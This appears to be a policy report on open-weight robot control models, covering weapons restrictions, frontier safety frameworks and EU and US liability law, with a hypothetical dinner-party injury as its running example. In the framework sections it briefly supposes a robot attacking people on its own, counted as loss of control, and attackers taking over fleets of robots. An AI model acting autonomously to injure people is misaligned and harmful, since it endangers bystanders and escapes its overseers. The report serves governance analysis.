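Many robot models come with no weapons ban to enforce. Neither the Google policy that predates π0 nor NVIDIA's newest agreement appears to contain one. OpenVLA may be an exception because it contains Llama 2, which Meta's use policy bars from military uses.

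### The 2022 pledge not to arm robots

A manufacturer can also restrict its own conduct. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or the software they develop for them, as Fortune (2022) reported. They also promised not to help others do so. Videos had shown people turning some of these companies' robots into weapons, according to The Robot Report.

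A manufacturer can keep the pledge by turning down a sale, whereas a license depends on copyright or on a customer's agreement. But no one inspects compliance or penalizes violations, and the pledge does not bind companies that did not sign it. Arms manufacturers have fitted guns to robot dogs made by Ghost Robotics, which did not sign. Two months after the pledge, Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) noted that a Chinese company had mounted a machine gun on a robot dog that a drone could drop from the air.

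Public evidence on compliance since then is incomplete, and the most serious questions concern Unitree. The rifle-carrying Unitree robot in the 2024 military exercise doesn't by itself prove a breach, because soldiers could have bought it from a reseller and armed it themselves. Unitree's partnership with a developer of the "Machine Wolf" may have broken the promise not to support others, depending on what the partners did together.

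The pledge does even less to control published weights. Unitree can refuse to sell a robot to an arms maker, but it can't stop that company from downloading UnifoLM-VLA-0. Unitree could keep the pledge while its model ran on armed robots, unless publishing a model counts as supporting everyone who uses it.

### Whether unenforceable terms still deter

A license restriction can influence a company even if it is never tested in court. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, treats the license as the first legal issue to check before using an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley expect some corporate users to obey doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts.

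Fear of bad publicity may also push companies to follow licenses. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten attracted attention in March 2026 for launching a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original license file. That dispute was about credit, not dangerous use, but it suggests that a well-known company risks embarrassment if it ignores a license.

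These pressures work best on companies that employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, and they work only if those companies see the terms. The contractor in the example never saw the weapons ban. Developers could make a ban harder to miss by stating it at the top of the model card as well as in the license, though someone who republished the model could delete it there too.

Restrictions can also deter legitimate safety research. Henderson and Lemley point out that Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith research. A similar clause in a robot model's license could discourage a university from testing how easily a policy's refusals can be trained away, even though an attacker could ignore the clause.

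A clear weapons ban in a model's license might still persuade an established arms manufacturer not to use that model. The manufacturer could choose another open model without a ban, so the main effect might be to keep one developer's work out of weapons. Some developers would consider that worthwhile, but the ban would do much more for public safety if the makers of the best open robot models all adopted it.

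## Whether frontier safety frameworks set limits for robot capabilities

A developer has little control over weights once people have downloaded them, so its most important safety decision is whether to publish them. Several AI companies have written frontier safety frameworks to guide such decisions. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has committed to add safeguards or withhold a model. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA set no threshold for what a model can do with a robot. European and Californian rules also mostly don't cover openly released robot models, largely because the rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model.

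### The thresholds in five company frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The table compares Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Simkin, Pope and colleagues.

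| Company | Main risks covered | Where robots appear |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Nowhere |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Not among the risk categories |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | As a field of research that AI might speed up |
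| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | As a new kind of output that may call for a new risk report |
| Simkin and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | As an intended use, rated 3 out of 5 for risk |

Anthropic lists robotics, along with energy, weapons development and AI itself, as a field in which automated research could upset the global balance of power. It is concerned about AI systems that help people develop much better robots. It sets no threshold for controlling robots, and for now it tests only for automated AI research.

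The entry in OpenAI's framework closest to a limit on robot capabilities is the "Critical" biological threshold. A model reaches it if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could do all the work of making a dangerous biological agent without human help. That equipment could include a laboratory robot arm, but the threshold would not apply to a robot that hurt someone directly.

Meta may publish a new risk report if it gives a released model a new ability, such as robot control, that makes the model much more capable in an area covered by Meta's safety framework. Those areas don't include physical injury by a robot, so the report would not have to address that risk.

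Google DeepMind develops some of the most capable robot policies, but its framework covers only frontier models, meaning those whose general reasoning and ability to act as agents approach or exceed those of other Google models. A model that outputs only actions, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, may not qualify. Google can also skip the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. The tester program for robot models is therefore not evidence that Google found a dangerous capability in them, or even that it looked for one under this framework.

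Thresholds can affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Galbot has since shown that GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated robot arm, but OpenAI has no threshold for that ability.

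### Why robots don't meet the criteria yet

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it adapted partly from Meta's. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

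A single robot arm wouldn't meet the criteria, because it can't injure thousands of people and someone could already use it to injure one person by remote control. A large number of robots eventually could. If each robot could injure one person, an attacker who took over all of the roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 would have to succeed with more than one in eight to injure 2,000 people. With a million humanoids in use, one in 500 would be enough. The same model could therefore become much more dangerous because people bought more robots, and a threshold based only on the model's abilities wouldn't account for that.

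### How NVIDIA scores robots

NVIDIA is the only one of the five companies that gives robotics a risk rating. Simkin and colleagues rate each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and use the highest of the three ratings. Robotics gets a 3 for intended use, the same as healthcare and transportation. At that level, engineering teams document their tests and safety measures and review them periodically. An autonomous agent under human oversight gets a 4, which requires a business unit leader's approval. One that acts without user approval gets a 5 and needs approval from an independent committee.

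Judged only by intended use, a GR00T model that moves apples and one trained on surgical recordings would both get an autonomy rating of 3. A household robot that worked unattended might get a 5, so the rating does reflect one of the main dangers.

NVIDIA's detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score of up to 64:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

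Higher numbers are worse on every factor, so a hazard scores higher if it is hard to detect or predict. Suppose a robot arm has a low probability (2) of causing a permanent injury (2) that would be instantaneous (2), hard to detect in advance (1) and random (2). The score is $2 \times (2+2) \times (1+2) = 24$. A permanent scratch on a countertop would also score 24 if it were equally likely, instantaneous, hard to detect and random. The formula is a poor basis for a robot threshold because it doesn't include how serious the damage is or how many people it affects.

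Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that NVIDIA has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model. They also write that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models in 2025, so the company presumably did not test GR00T for the frontier hazards in the table.

### Robot developers without a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. NVIDIA is the only major publisher of robot model weights among them. Physical Intelligence and Hugging Face are missing, as are the humanoid makers Unitree, AgiBot, Tesla, Figure AI and Boston Dynamics. The list cites the September 2025 version of Google's framework, so it would not include anything the missing companies published later.

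Physical Intelligence could publish a much more capable successor to π0 without breaking any known commitment about dangerous capabilities. Google's thresholds might not stop it from publishing a robot model either, but Google has set up a process through which it could add a threshold for robots.

### What European and American rules cover

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which probably explains why the public rules cover much the same risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers who follow the code must also look for other risks, and METR (2025) includes this duty in a sample framework based on the code. A developer could add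 physical harm by robots under that duty, but only for a model that the code covers.

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, separately from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the Californian and European requirements. The new framework counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or injuries.

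The document also counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A robot that attacked people on its own could qualify. But a faulty policy that caused one fatal accident in each of 60 homes over a year might not count, because the deaths would probably be 60 separate incidents.

US federal measures don't set limits for robot capabilities either. The White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework, and the bills in Congress restrict robots by country of origin, regardless of what their control policies can do.

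### Why compute thresholds miss robot policies

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A lower threshold, $10^{23}$, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

A developer can estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

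where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text or images. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to produce its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Google trained the language model inside PaliGemma, π0's 3-billion-parameter backbone, on about 3 trillion tokens of text. If all 3 billion parameters had processed those tokens, the training would have taken

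$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^{12}) = 5.4 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. This leaves out the training of the image encoder, PaliGemma's later training on images and text, and Physical Intelligence's training on robot data. Even if these tripled the total, it would be about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$.

| Level | Operations | Tokens needed by a 3-billion-parameter model | π0, if the total is $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
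|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ | 5.6 trillion | Slightly above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | 560 trillion | About 60 times below |
| California, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 5,600 trillion | About 600 times below |

Alibaba's Qwen3, a newer backbone, comes closer to the EU's higher compute threshold. The Qwen3 language models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so a 4-billion-parameter version took roughly $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is clearly above the lower threshold but less than a tenth of the higher one.

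Most of this computation goes into teaching the backbone about text and images, so the total is a weak indicator of how well a robot moves. SmolVLA outscored the much larger π0 on real tasks. A poor robot policy could exceed all three levels if it were built on an enormous language model, and an excellent one with a small backbone could stay below the two higher levels. Simkin and colleagues argue that, for AI in general, intended use, capabilities and autonomy indicate risk better than compute does.

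### Whether a robot policy counts as general-purpose

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A robot policy that outputs only motor commands does not meet the second condition, however many tasks it can do.

The guidelines allow exceptions because the legal definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A policy that could control many kinds of robot to cook, clean and repair things might meet this definition. Current open policies are less likely to meet it because they often fail at unfamiliar tasks.

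Under the language condition, Gemini Robotics 1.5 is more likely to count as general-purpose than On-Device 2 because it can write down its reasoning. The rules could therefore apply more readily to the model whose decisions people can check more easily. A developer whose model is near the threshold would have a small incentive to remove the written output.

### Whether robots need a threshold now

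Most open robot policies are still too unreliable to help much with an attack, and there are not yet enough capable robots for a catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI tracks. Existing rules on machine safety also apply to many finished robots, whatever software they run. Companies have reason to keep their frameworks short, since every added category takes attention from biological weapons and cyberattacks. A category for robots might also require a small robotics company to pay for tests that its model would obviously pass.

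These are good reasons not to restrict π0 today, but weaker reasons to have no threshold at all. Frameworks have to prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", as the Frontier Model Forum puts it. Preparation matters more for open weights because developers can't recall them. Robot abilities are improving quickly, as the jump in RoboDojo scores in mid-2026 showed. A company that waited until its next model seemed dangerous would have to choose a limit while under pressure to release that model.

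The "research categories" in OpenAI's framework already offer a suitable compromise. They cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five of the framework's criteria. OpenAI commits to studying how the harm might happen, developing tests and sharing summaries where feasible. If OpenAI or Google added robot control to such a list, that company could start measuring the risk without restricting any current model.

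### What a robot threshold could measure

None of the five companies appears to have proposed a measure for robots. Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory testing, but a release threshold also needs a specific level of ability.

A test for robots could follow the method used for the biological thresholds, where OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. One group of novices could get a downloadable policy, and another group could get remote controls and ordinary programming tools. Both groups would try to get several robots to do harmless tasks that require the same skills as harmful ones, such as carrying an object through an unfamiliar building and handing it to a particular person. The testers would record how many robots each novice could run without supervision.

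For open weights, the testers should also let participants fine-tune the policy and pair it with the best publicly available planner. Meta already plans to test open-weight models on the assumption that an adversary will train them further.

A threshold would also have to account for models that are already public. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to accept more risk if comparable models are available with weaker safeguards. If Google applied that rule to robots, each capable policy that Physical Intelligence or Unitree published would make it easier for Google to justify publishing its own. That is reasonable for one release, but repeated small increases in risk could take every developer past a limit that none would have crossed alone. A fixed upper limit on capability, such as enabling one novice to run ten robots unattended, would prevent this only if all the main publishers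 of robot weights adopted it.

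## Who is liable and who is regulated when a robot runs on downloaded weights

In both the European Union and the United States, a company that sells a defective robot usually has to compensate the people the robot injures, even if the defect came from weights the company downloaded for free. An injured person will find it much harder to claim from whoever published the weights. Safety regulators deal mainly with the finished machine.

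In a hypothetical case, a ten-person company in Munich downloads π0.5 and fine-tunes it to clear tables. It installs the model on a two-armed mobile robot body that it imports from China, and starts selling the robots for home use in March 2027. A customer dims the lights for a dinner party. As a guest reaches for her glass, the robot's arm swings into her, breaks her wrist and knocks her phone to the floor. She did not buy the robot and has never seen a license for it.

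### Claiming from the seller in Europe

The guest's best claim is against the Munich company, under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive explicitly counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The guest has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

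A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented it and how people can be expected to use it. Guests and dim lights are normal in a home, so if a table-clearing robot hits people at dinner, its manufacturer would struggle to defend it.

She can claim for her injury and the income she lost because of it. She can also claim for the phone unless she used it only for work. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

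Proving a defect in a neural network would be difficult, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
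- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't escape liability by blaming π0.5, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into its product. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers almost exactly this situation. If a manufacturer builds noncommercial free software into a commercial product, the injured person can hold the manufacturer liable, but not the software's author.

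The company's best defense might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Open research weakens this defense. Fei and colleagues showed in 2025 that changes in lighting and camera position could make robot policies fail, so a company that never tested its robot in dim light would struggle to argue that the problem was undiscoverable. The company also stays responsible for software it can still update, including for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

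### Claiming from the hardware maker

If a force limit in the arm failed, the Chinese manufacturer would be liable as the maker of a defective component. The guest could claim the full amount from either company. She could also claim from the component's importer, which here is the Munich company.

If the arm did exactly what π0.5 commanded, the hardware maker has a good defense, because it can argue that the defect lay in the design of the complete robot. The result would be similar if the Munich company had bought finished household robots and replaced their software. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it as its manufacturer.

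### Claiming from the publisher of the weights

Physical Intelligence would have several defenses. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The robot meets that condition, but Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in September 2025. Its liability therefore probably depends on the older law, under which it was unclear whether software was a product. The same is true of every other robot checkpoint published before the directive's cutoff date.

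For later checkpoints, the main obstacle is an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. According to the preamble, the exemption does not apply if the developer charges a price, or collects personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

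A free release can still be commercial, however. The directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, and its preamble gives sponsoring campaigns as an example. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) argues that a free tool on a company's website would probably not be exempt. The table applies these tests to future checkpoints from four publishers, assuming their release terms stay the same.

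| Publisher | In favor of the exemption | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The universities behind OpenVLA | Research purpose, no price | Llama 2's license restricts use |
| Physical Intelligence | No price, public repository | A company that sought feedback and partners; Google's restrictions on use |
| NVIDIA | No price; newer licenses have few restrictions | Free models help sell its chips |
| Unitree | No price | Sells robots; asks for contact information before one download |

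The preamble describes free software as software that anyone may run, copy, study, change and share, so a developer whose license forbids military use might lose the exemption that it would keep by allowing every use. Lawmakers probably did not intend to penalize such a ban, but a court could read the text that way.

The directive doesn't mention weights, but a court would probably treat a checkpoint released with the code to run it as software. The preamble excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product, and a publisher might also argue that weights are information rather than software. However, weights are closer to a working part than to a document, since a computer uses them directly to calculate each movement.

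Even a publisher that is covered can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, for example during fine-tuning. Open weights would help the guest check this, because her expert could download the original π0.5, run it in the same scene as the Munich company's version, and see whether both swing the arm. With a closed model, she would need a court order or the developer's cooperation to run that test.

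### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must pass by December 9, 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

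Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry draft as of December 4. The Netherlands and Slovakia also expected to pass their laws in the autumn and may have done so.

The Munich company's guest can therefore rely on the new German law. If the accident happened in a country that had missed the deadline, she would have a weaker position, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts would still have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

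National laws will still differ somewhat after every country has acted. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions in complex cases.

### Safety rules before the robot goes on sale

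Liability law compensates people after an accident. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. The regulation applies from January 20, 2027, two months before the Munich company's first sale.

The regulation has special rules for machine learning in safety functions, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near. If a safety function relies on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess that system. A conventional safety scanner would not trigger this requirement. π0.5 probably would not either, because it controls how the arms move and does not perform a safety function.

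It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that learned from data but no longer changes after sale. If the Munich company trained a network to detect people and then froze its weights, it could argue that the system does not evolve. But the danger that the network misses someone is the same whether or not it keeps learning, so a cautious manufacturer would use a conventional sensor or seek the assessment.

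The control systems of autonomous machines with self-evolving behavior must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A learned policy alone can't guarantee this. The company could do so with a low-level controller that stops the arms at fixed boundaries whatever the policy commands. But boundaries wide enough for clearing a table would still let the arms reach a guest.

The Machinery Regulation might not cover this robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but a two-armed robot with wireless networking is harder to classify.

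### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to high-risk systems. An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these duties apply to machines. Manufacturers of high-risk machines will follow equivalent requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation, instead of following the AI Act directly. Those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganizing the obligations without removing them, but notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

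The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Lawmakers explained that functions solely for automation or convenience are not safety functions, but a policy that clears tables for convenience can still endanger people when it fails. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose. π0.5 might therefore count as a safety component under the AI Act even though it performs no safety function under the Machinery Regulation. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the robot needed an independent assessment.

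If the Munich company's robot counts as radio equipment, it would fall outside the Machinery Regulation but not necessarily outside the AI Act. Radio equipment is still one of the products to which the Act's high-risk duties will apply directly from August 2, 2028.

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless someone puts them on the market as high-risk systems or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. The exemption would not cover the Munich company's robot if it were high-risk. The exemption would help the publisher of a robot policy more, though separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

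Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one also takes over the provider's duties. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The remaining supply-chain duties are now much weaker for machinery. They are not among the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to machines, and the Commission does not have to reflect them in the Machinery Regulation. Unless it does so anyway, the Munich company could have to document a model's risks without any right to learn from Physical Intelligence how it trained or tested the model.

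The list does include monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. From August 2028, manufacturers of high-risk robots should therefore have to report serious injuries, which would be better than relying on news stories, as happens now. If the authorities also asked which checkpoint the robot used, they could find a fault shared by robots from several manufacturers.

### Cybersecurity and the timetable

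The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security weaknesses in connected products, such as a remote-access service that lets intruders control a robot. It doesn't address a policy that moves the robot badly without any intruder. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, and organizations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. A manufacturer that builds free software into a product must check that the software doesn't make the product insecure.

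The reporting rules are already in force. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product.

| Date | EU rule | Effect on a robot seller |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Must report exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents |
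| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Liable without fault for defects, including in software |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Needs an independent assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Relevant if the robot has a listed use, such as emotion recognition |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Must design for security and supply security updates |
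| August 2, 2028 | AI Act, regulated products, and matching machinery rules | Must meet requirements for high-risk AI |

### Robot safety standards

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set broad goals, and engineers rely on technical standards for the details. Standards are normally voluntary, but in the EU, if a manufacturer follows an officially recognized standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

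The best-known robot standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. One part covers industrial robots, and the other covers complete installations, including how a robot shares space with workers. The standard includes requirements for functional safety, work that NVIDIA said it had not done for GR00T N1. A company that put π0.5 on a factory arm would need to follow both parts, and showing that the policy usually completes its task would not be enough to meet them.

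The Munich company would look mainly to a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers robots that provide personal care and assistance. If it replaced the wheeled base with legs, cutting the power would no longer reliably make the robot safe. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that must actively balance. It would be a useful guide for a household humanoid, but it is intended for workplaces.

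Meeting a standard is good evidence that the robot was reasonably safe, but the company can still lose in court if a judge finds a defect that the standard did not address. None of these standards covers how the publisher of a base model should test its weights before release.

### The same accident in the United States

If the dinner party took place in the United States, state law would govern most of the claims. The details vary by state, but the guest could normally sue for both negligence and strict product liability.

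Strict liability resembles the European system. A commercial seller is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and courts have extended this liability to injuries to bystanders. In many states, though, someone who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. The guest's lawyer could point to a lower speed limit or a sensor that stops the arm near people. A missing warning can also make a product defective.

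Physical Intelligence might argue that weights are not a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, defines products as tangible property and other things distributed in a similar way. Courts have refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but they have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A robot policy is much more like an aeronautical chart than the ideas in a book.

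The most relevant AI case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, along with claims against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling on whether an AI model is a product. The case also concerned a commercial app that the company ran itself, not publicly downloadable weights.

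In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The bill would remove one of Physical Intelligence's arguments, but courts would still have to decide who is responsible when another company has fine-tuned the model.

A publisher that gives weights away may still be liable. The *Restatement* applies strict liability to commercial distributors as well as sellers, including those who provide a product to promote another commercial activity. NVIDIA, which sells chips, fits that description better than a university.

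### Components and negligence

The component-parts doctrine is probably a publisher's strongest defense under American law. A company that supplies a sound component is not liable merely because somebody else builds it into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into the product and that integration caused the defect.

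Physical Intelligence took no part in the integration, because it did not know about the Munich company's robot, choose its controller or see its recordings. If its engineers had helped to adapt π0.5 for the robot, its defense would be much weaker. The hardware maker could use the same defense, provided its arm worked as specified.

To show that π0.5 itself was defective, the guest would have to identify what a safe base model should do. This is difficult because Physical Intelligence presents the model as a starting point for fine-tuning. Ordinary failures on an unfamiliar robot would probably not be enough. The guest would have a stronger case if the model tended to swing at people in dim light, the publisher knew about it, and the tendency survived fine-tuning.

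Negligence doesn't depend on whether weights are a product or whether the publisher sold anything. The guest would have to show that the publisher owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand described carelessness in 1947 as failing to take a precaution when

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a warning to keep people out of reach costs a publisher $200 in staff time. If 1,000 people download the model, and the warning would spare each of them a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 injury, the expected saving is

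$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$50{,}000 = \$5{,}000.$$

By this test the publisher should have included the warning. The guest might still lose, because the Munich company's engineers already knew that a robot arm can hit people, and a warning probably wouldn't have changed what they did. Someone injured by an inexperienced hobbyist's robot could argue more convincingly that a warning would have made a difference. In either case, a publisher that concealed a specific fault would be more likely to be held liable, because even experienced engineers could not have known about it.

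American regulators also focus on the finished robot. Household products generally don't need approval before sale, but companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. It could act against the robot's seller much as the road safety agency acted against comma.ai.

### What disclaimers and indemnities do

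Most open licenses provide a model "as is", meaning without any promise that it works. If π0.5 performs badly and customers return their robots, the Munich company will probably be unable to recover its losses from Physical Intelligence, because it accepted a free model on those terms.

The guest has no contract with either company, so a disclaimer in their license can't take away her claim. The European Union also prohibits any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability under the directive to an injured person. American courts generally reach the same result for injuries from new products, so even the robot's buyer could usually sue despite a disclaimer in the sales contract.

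An indemnity, such as the one in NVIDIA's newer licenses, only decides which company finally pays. If the robot ran an NVIDIA model and a court ordered NVIDIA to compensate the guest, NVIDIA would have to pay her without waiting to recover the money from the Munich company. If that company had gone bankrupt, NVIDIA would bear the loss itself.

European law also lets a manufacturer that pays compensation agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose defective component caused the damage. The guest could still claim from the software company if the directive covered it.

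A specific safety warning can protect a publisher from liability better than a general disclaimer, because courts consider a product's presentation and instructions when deciding whether it is defective. If NVIDIA tells manufacturers that it has not tested a model for functional safety, it can argue that they should have added their own safeguards. NVIDIA left that warning off later model cards, which gave engineers less information and may have weakened its own defense.

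### Whether regulating the finished robot is enough

There is a good case for putting most of the responsibility on the seller. The Munich company chose the arm's strength, set its speed limits and decided to sell it to families. It could also test the complete robot in a dim kitchen, which Physical Intelligence could not do because the robot did not yet exist. A seller that has to pay for injuries also has a reason to choose a better-tested model and buy insurance.

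If every publisher of weights were liable, a university would probably stop releasing them, because it can't insure itself against all the machines that strangers might build with them. Its researchers would lose the ability to compare and repair policies, while large companies with legal departments could carry on. The European exemption for noncommercial software is sensible for this reason.

But this approach fails the guest if no seller can pay. If a small company without insurance goes bankrupt and the publisher is exempt, she could have a valid claim but receive no compensation. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but the directive doesn't require them to. Compulsory insurance for sellers of strong household robots would fill this gap without discouraging anyone from publishing weights.

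The rules also largely do not cover hobbyists. If the host had bought the arms and installed π0.5 as a weekend project, nobody would have sold the finished robot or put it to commercial use. The Product Liability Directive counts people who build a product for their own use as manufacturers, but it would not make the host liable because it covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. The Machinery Regulation exempts nonprofessional users who modify machines for their own use. The guest could still sue the host for carelessness, but the law would not have required anyone to check the robot before dinner. The lack of a required check is tolerable for a small hobby arm like the SO-101 but much less so for a secondhand industrial arm.

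Regulating each robot separately also deals poorly with a fault in a shared model. Each manufacturer would investigate only its own accidents, and the publisher might be the first to notice a pattern. A narrow duty on commercial publishers to describe what they had tested, accept injury reports and warn users about faults they knew of could help. Publishers could do this without predicting every robot that might run their weights, and it would cost little compared with training a model. However, hobbyists might not read the warnings, and the duty would not make anyone replace a checkpoint already running on a robot at home.
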